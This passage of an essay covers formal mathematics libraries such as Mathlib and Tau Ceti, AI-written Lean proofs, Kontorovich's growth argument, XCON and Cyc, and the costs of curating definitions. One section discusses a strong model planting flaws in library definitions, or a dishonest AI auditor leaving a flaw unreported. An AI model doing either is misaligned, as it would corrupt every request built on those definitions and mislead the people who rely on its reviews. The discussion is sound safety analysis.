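AI tools add to the queue. One entry on the Lean community's *Maintainers page* from May 2026, labelled as generated by a language model, added 151 lines and had 58 comments, some from automatic reviewers. The prover Aristotle produced the first proof, and the author refined it with Claude Code, a programming assistant. The author wasn't sure that the intended follow-up work belonged in Mathlib, and neither tool could settle that.

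In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman blames AI tools for part of the growth in open proposals, but admits that there are no statistics over time to support this, only maintainers' reports of more spam.

### Whether the library can catch up with mathematics

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist, cannot formally state most of the theorems that interest him, let alone prove them. As Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, describes the problem, mathematics grows exponentially at some rate δ and formal libraries grow exponentially at a rate ε. If M is the amount of mathematics and L the size of the library, the share that is formal changes like this:

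```
M(t) = M₀ · e^(δt)
L(t) = L₀ · e^(εt)

L(t) / M(t) = (L₀ / M₀) · e^((ε − δ)t)
```

If δ is larger than ε, the exponent is negative and the share shrinks towards zero, so formalisation never catches up. Kontorovich believes this is the case now but gives no measurements of either rate.

Mathlib's own record doesn't look exponential. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, noticed that the library was adding a fairly constant number of lines per month, although the total number of contributors kept rising. He suggested that for every person who joined, another stopped. Later figures fit his reading. The count for 2021 comes from the Lean community's *2021* review of the year, and the later one is the count from November 2025:

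| Period | Lines of code at the start | Lines of code at the end | Added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 284,441 | 473,644 | 189,000 |
| January 2022 to November 2025 | 473,644 | 1,252,077 | about 203,000 |

The comparison is rough because the move to Lean 4 falls in the second period. But yearly additions barely changed while the library more than doubled, so its growth rate fell from 67% in 2021 to about 16% in 2025.

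Mathematics is unlikely to be growing by 16% a year, since it would then double in less than five years, so Kontorovich's inequality is probably wrong about present rates. His worry could still come true later, because a library that adds the same amount every year grows at an ever lower rate. At 2.5 million lines of code, the same additions would amount to only 8%, and any steady exponential growth in mathematics would eventually exceed the library's growth rate.

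Kontorovich hopes that AI will raise ε, using several programs, with a person stepping in when useful. One program breaks a textbook argument into small steps, another translates the steps into Lean, a third proves them, and a fourth decides what to retry. He tried this on the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational and got about 140 lines of Lean. Mathlib already has the theorem, so he could have searched for it and cited it by name instead.

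AI systems have since become far more productive. The Lean FRO's timeline for July 2026 includes a 1.2-million-line proof, written by AI with human help, about an old question of Erdős on distances between points. It is about as long as all of Mathlib was in November 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Kevin Buzzard's project had been working to formalize since late 2023.

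These proofs help a translator less than their size suggests. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number greater than 2, which can be written in Lean using only school arithmetic. The proof uses many advanced concepts, but an odd formal definition of one of them doesn't make the theorem false if the proof still passes the checker. Only the definitions that appear in the statement have to be faithful. AI systems can therefore produce proofs quickly without anyone reading them, but someone still has to judge whether each definition that people want to use in requests is faithful.

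### Libraries that AI systems write

The response to the flood of AI-written code that takes the least work is to keep it in a separate repository and not review it. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed such a repository under the name "merely true", and thequantummilkman's post reprints their description. Only people or organisations with an identifiable owner could contribute, but the repository would automatically accept anything from them that compiled without gaps or added axioms. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and hope that someone's AI system would repair and restore it. thequantummilkman would rather keep the broken theorems with blank proofs, so that Lean updates don't regularly wipe out large parts of the repository.

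"Merely true" is a sensible standard for theorems, but a definition is neither true nor false. The wrong definition of polynomial growth from Formal Conjectures would have passed every check in this repository, along with any theorems proved from it. A translator could borrow facts from such a collection to help the solver, but writing requests in terms of its definitions would be risky.

Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, is more ambitious. It is a single library built on Mathlib and supported by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. People write the review criteria and the roadmaps that describe which mathematics to formalise. AI systems write all the code and review it. The roadmaps include reductive algebraic groups and partial differential equations. Partial differential equations is one of the subjects in which Browning and colleagues could state very few of the *Annals* theorems.

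Under the review criteria, the AI reviewers should look for misformalisations, statements that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions, and difficulties that an author has moved elsewhere without solving. A single change may add up to 3,000 lines, twenty times as many as the Mathlib proposal with 58 comments. The software for reviewing every proposal automatically is switched off, so people start each review themselves.

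Tau Ceti's founders say AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They expect people to come to trust a definition as more theorems build on it and connect it to other parts of mathematics, and they are also working on tools to help people audit long chains of definitions. By late August 2026, Reservoir's *TauCeti* page listed nine packages that depended on the library, but at least two came from Lean's own developers, so the number is weak evidence of outside trust.

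Tau Ceti needs much the same upkeep as Mathlib, but the work is automated. A program looks every hour for a recent version of Mathlib that builds, and AI workers then repair whatever that version broke in Tau Ceti. AINTLIB, a number-theory library, has a similar setup, in which one AI coordinator writes the tasks and several workers carry them out.

Contributors pay for the AI systems that write their code. The project has almost no budget for reviews and hopes that its largest contributors will eventually pay for them. Its founders worry that this way of working could exclude researchers who can't afford the systems.

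Tau Ceti doesn't send its results to Mathlib, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt them. This spares Mathlib's reviewers thousands of extra proposals, but it leaves a translator's builders to choose between a smaller library that people have reviewed and a larger one that they mostly haven't.

### Does such a library still replace the strong model?

If a strong model writes a library that a weak translator then uses, one could say that the library replaces the strong model, or that the translation still depends on the strong model's capability but uses it earlier.

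Because the strong model writes its definitions before any request arrives, it cannot shape them to suit a particular user or to make a particular claim easier to prove. People can take as long as they like to inspect and test the definitions, and once the library is finished, its owners can switch the strong model off. This would address most of the worries that lead some safety researchers to prefer a weak translator, since the strong model never interacts with the people making requests.

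A library needs continual upkeep because Mathlib keeps changing and new requests need new definitions. Tau Ceti relies on capable AI workers to keep up with both. A model with aims of its own could do more damage through a library than through a single translation, because every later request that used a definition would inherit any flaw the model had planted in it. AI reviewers may share the author's blind spots and miss the flaw. Being able to inspect the library helps only if someone does so, and Tau Ceti's founders designed their process so that people don't need to read the code.

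Whether people need to check a library's definitions depends on what the library is for. If the aim is to save money and avoid ordinary mistakes, it hardly matters who wrote the definitions, and an AI-written library replaces the strong model for every request it covers. If the aim is to avoid trusting a strong model, only the definitions that people have read and understood help.

Reading the definitions may take less work than it sounds. If a specialist needed 15 minutes for each one, a library with as many definitions as Mathlib would take about 27,000 hours, or 16 years of one person's work. Fifteen minutes is a guess, and it would be far too little for a perfectoid space. But people could read only the definitions that appear in requests and the ones those depend on, and leave definitions that occur only in proofs to the checker.

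Tau Ceti's roadmaps already contain a small amount of Lean that people control. If its founders put the most important definitions there, AI systems could write the theorems around them without being able to change what the definitions mean.

Strong models can also audit definitions that people wrote, as they did for Browning and colleagues' files. An auditor only reports problems and a person decides what to change, so the model has less influence than an author would. A dishonest auditor could still leave a flaw unreported.

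### XCON and Cyc

XCON was an earlier attempt to replace general competence with hand-written knowledge. It was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules written by specialists. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began developing it in 1978 for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in so many combinations of parts that its orders were often incomplete or inconsistent. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out how to arrange all the parts.

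Barker and O'Connor, who worked at Digital, estimated in 1989 that XCON and its companion systems saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about twelve rules every working day, and the rule base was becoming hard to modify as it grew.

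Cyc had a much wider aim. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down the common-sense knowledge that people take for granted, so that programs could reason with it. In 1995 he reported that it had taken a person-century of work and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. That is roughly 10,000 axioms per person per year, more than many formalisers manage. But there was no list of everything that people take for granted, so nobody could say how much was missing.

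XCON was expensive to maintain because Digital kept changing its products. Employee handbooks and engineering requirements also change, and their owners should expect to revise the formal rules each time. Mathematics is easier to keep up with because a cyclic group, for example, is the same today as it was a century ago. Mathlib's definitions still change when contributors find better designs or when Lean changes.

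A proof assistant also makes changes safer than they were in XCON, where a new rule could interfere with old ones without anyone noticing. Lean rechecks stored proofs, which exposes many such conflicts. A restricted policy language gives less protection. Its solver can find contradictions between rules, but it doesn't detect a wrong rule that is consistent with the others.

Cyc is a warning for anyone who wants formal definitions of everyday concepts, such as the distress that a hospital robot must not cause, because these concepts have many exceptions and depend on one another. The warning applies less to mathematics, where definitions are exact and each subject has a standard set of basic concepts. Cyc's builders also hoped their axioms would make it possible for a computer to understand ordinary language. A formal library doesn't need to provide this ability because a learned model can.

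Kontorovich cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken solutions that experts crafted for one field. On this view, larger models will outperform hand-written translation grammars and tuned prompts, and the results for translating ordinary English already suggest this.

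But Kontorovich also argues that better models don't remove the need for formal statements. He imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He wouldn't rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he had learned to read the formal statements well enough to know that they meant what he intended. Reviewed definitions make this kind of reading possible, and they would be just as useful however capable the translator model was.

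### When a library pays for itself

Whether curation is worth its cost depends on how often people use the result. Suppose a library costs B to build, stays in use for T years, costs U a year to keep up and serves N requests a year. Suppose also that a person still spends r on checking each translation. Then the cost of one request is:

```
cost per request = (B / T + U) / N + r
```

Without the library, an expert has to check each request in full, at a cost of E. The library is cheaper if:

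```
N · (E − r)  >  B / T + U
```

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A team builds definitions for a branch of engineering for $300,000 and uses them for five years, with $60,000 a year for upkeep. The library serves 2,000 requests a year, and nobody checks the translations afterwards, so r is 0. An expert's full check would cost $100. The library then costs $60 per request. The table changes one input at a time:

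| Change | Library's cost per request | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | Library |
| Building costs twice as much | $90 | Library |
| Upkeep costs twice as much | $90 | Library |
| Half as many requests | $120 | Expert |
| 200 requests a year | $600 | Expert |
| 20,000 requests a year | $6 | Library |

The break-even point is 1,200 requests a year. Halving the cost of the expert's check would also change which option is cheaper, since $50 is less than $60. But hourly labor costs vary only by a factor of a few, while the number of requests can range from one to several million, so the number of requests usually matters more.

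The cost of formalising a company's leave policy is spread over many questions. If the policy costs $4,000 to formalise and $2,000 a year to maintain, and employees ask 10,000 questions a year, the cost over five years is 28 cents per question. A concept that appears in only one research paper is used once, so the whole cost falls on that use. Browning and colleagues needed ten months to formalise 50 *Annals* statements, even though they chose mostly theorems that needed few new definitions.

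Most users of Mathlib do little curation themselves because other people have already built the library. Someone who builds a translator on top of it only has to add missing definitions and keep up with new versions. Mathlib's volunteers also had their own reasons for writing it, such as teaching, research and enjoyment, so translation doesn't have to justify the work by itself.

If people still have to check every translation, a library needs more requests to break even. In the engineering example, a $50 check of each translation brings the total to $110 per request and doubles the break-even point to 2,400 requests a year. If the check costs as much as the expert's full review, the library never breaks even, however many requests it serves. AI systems that write definitions lower B, and perhaps U, but they lower r only if the definitions make each translation easier to judge.

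The formula also leaves out the cost of a misformalisation that nobody catches. An error in formalising a staff handbook might lead to a wrongly refused day of leave, but one in a medical device could cost far more than everything else in the formula combined, which would give the builders reason to pay for both the library and the expert.
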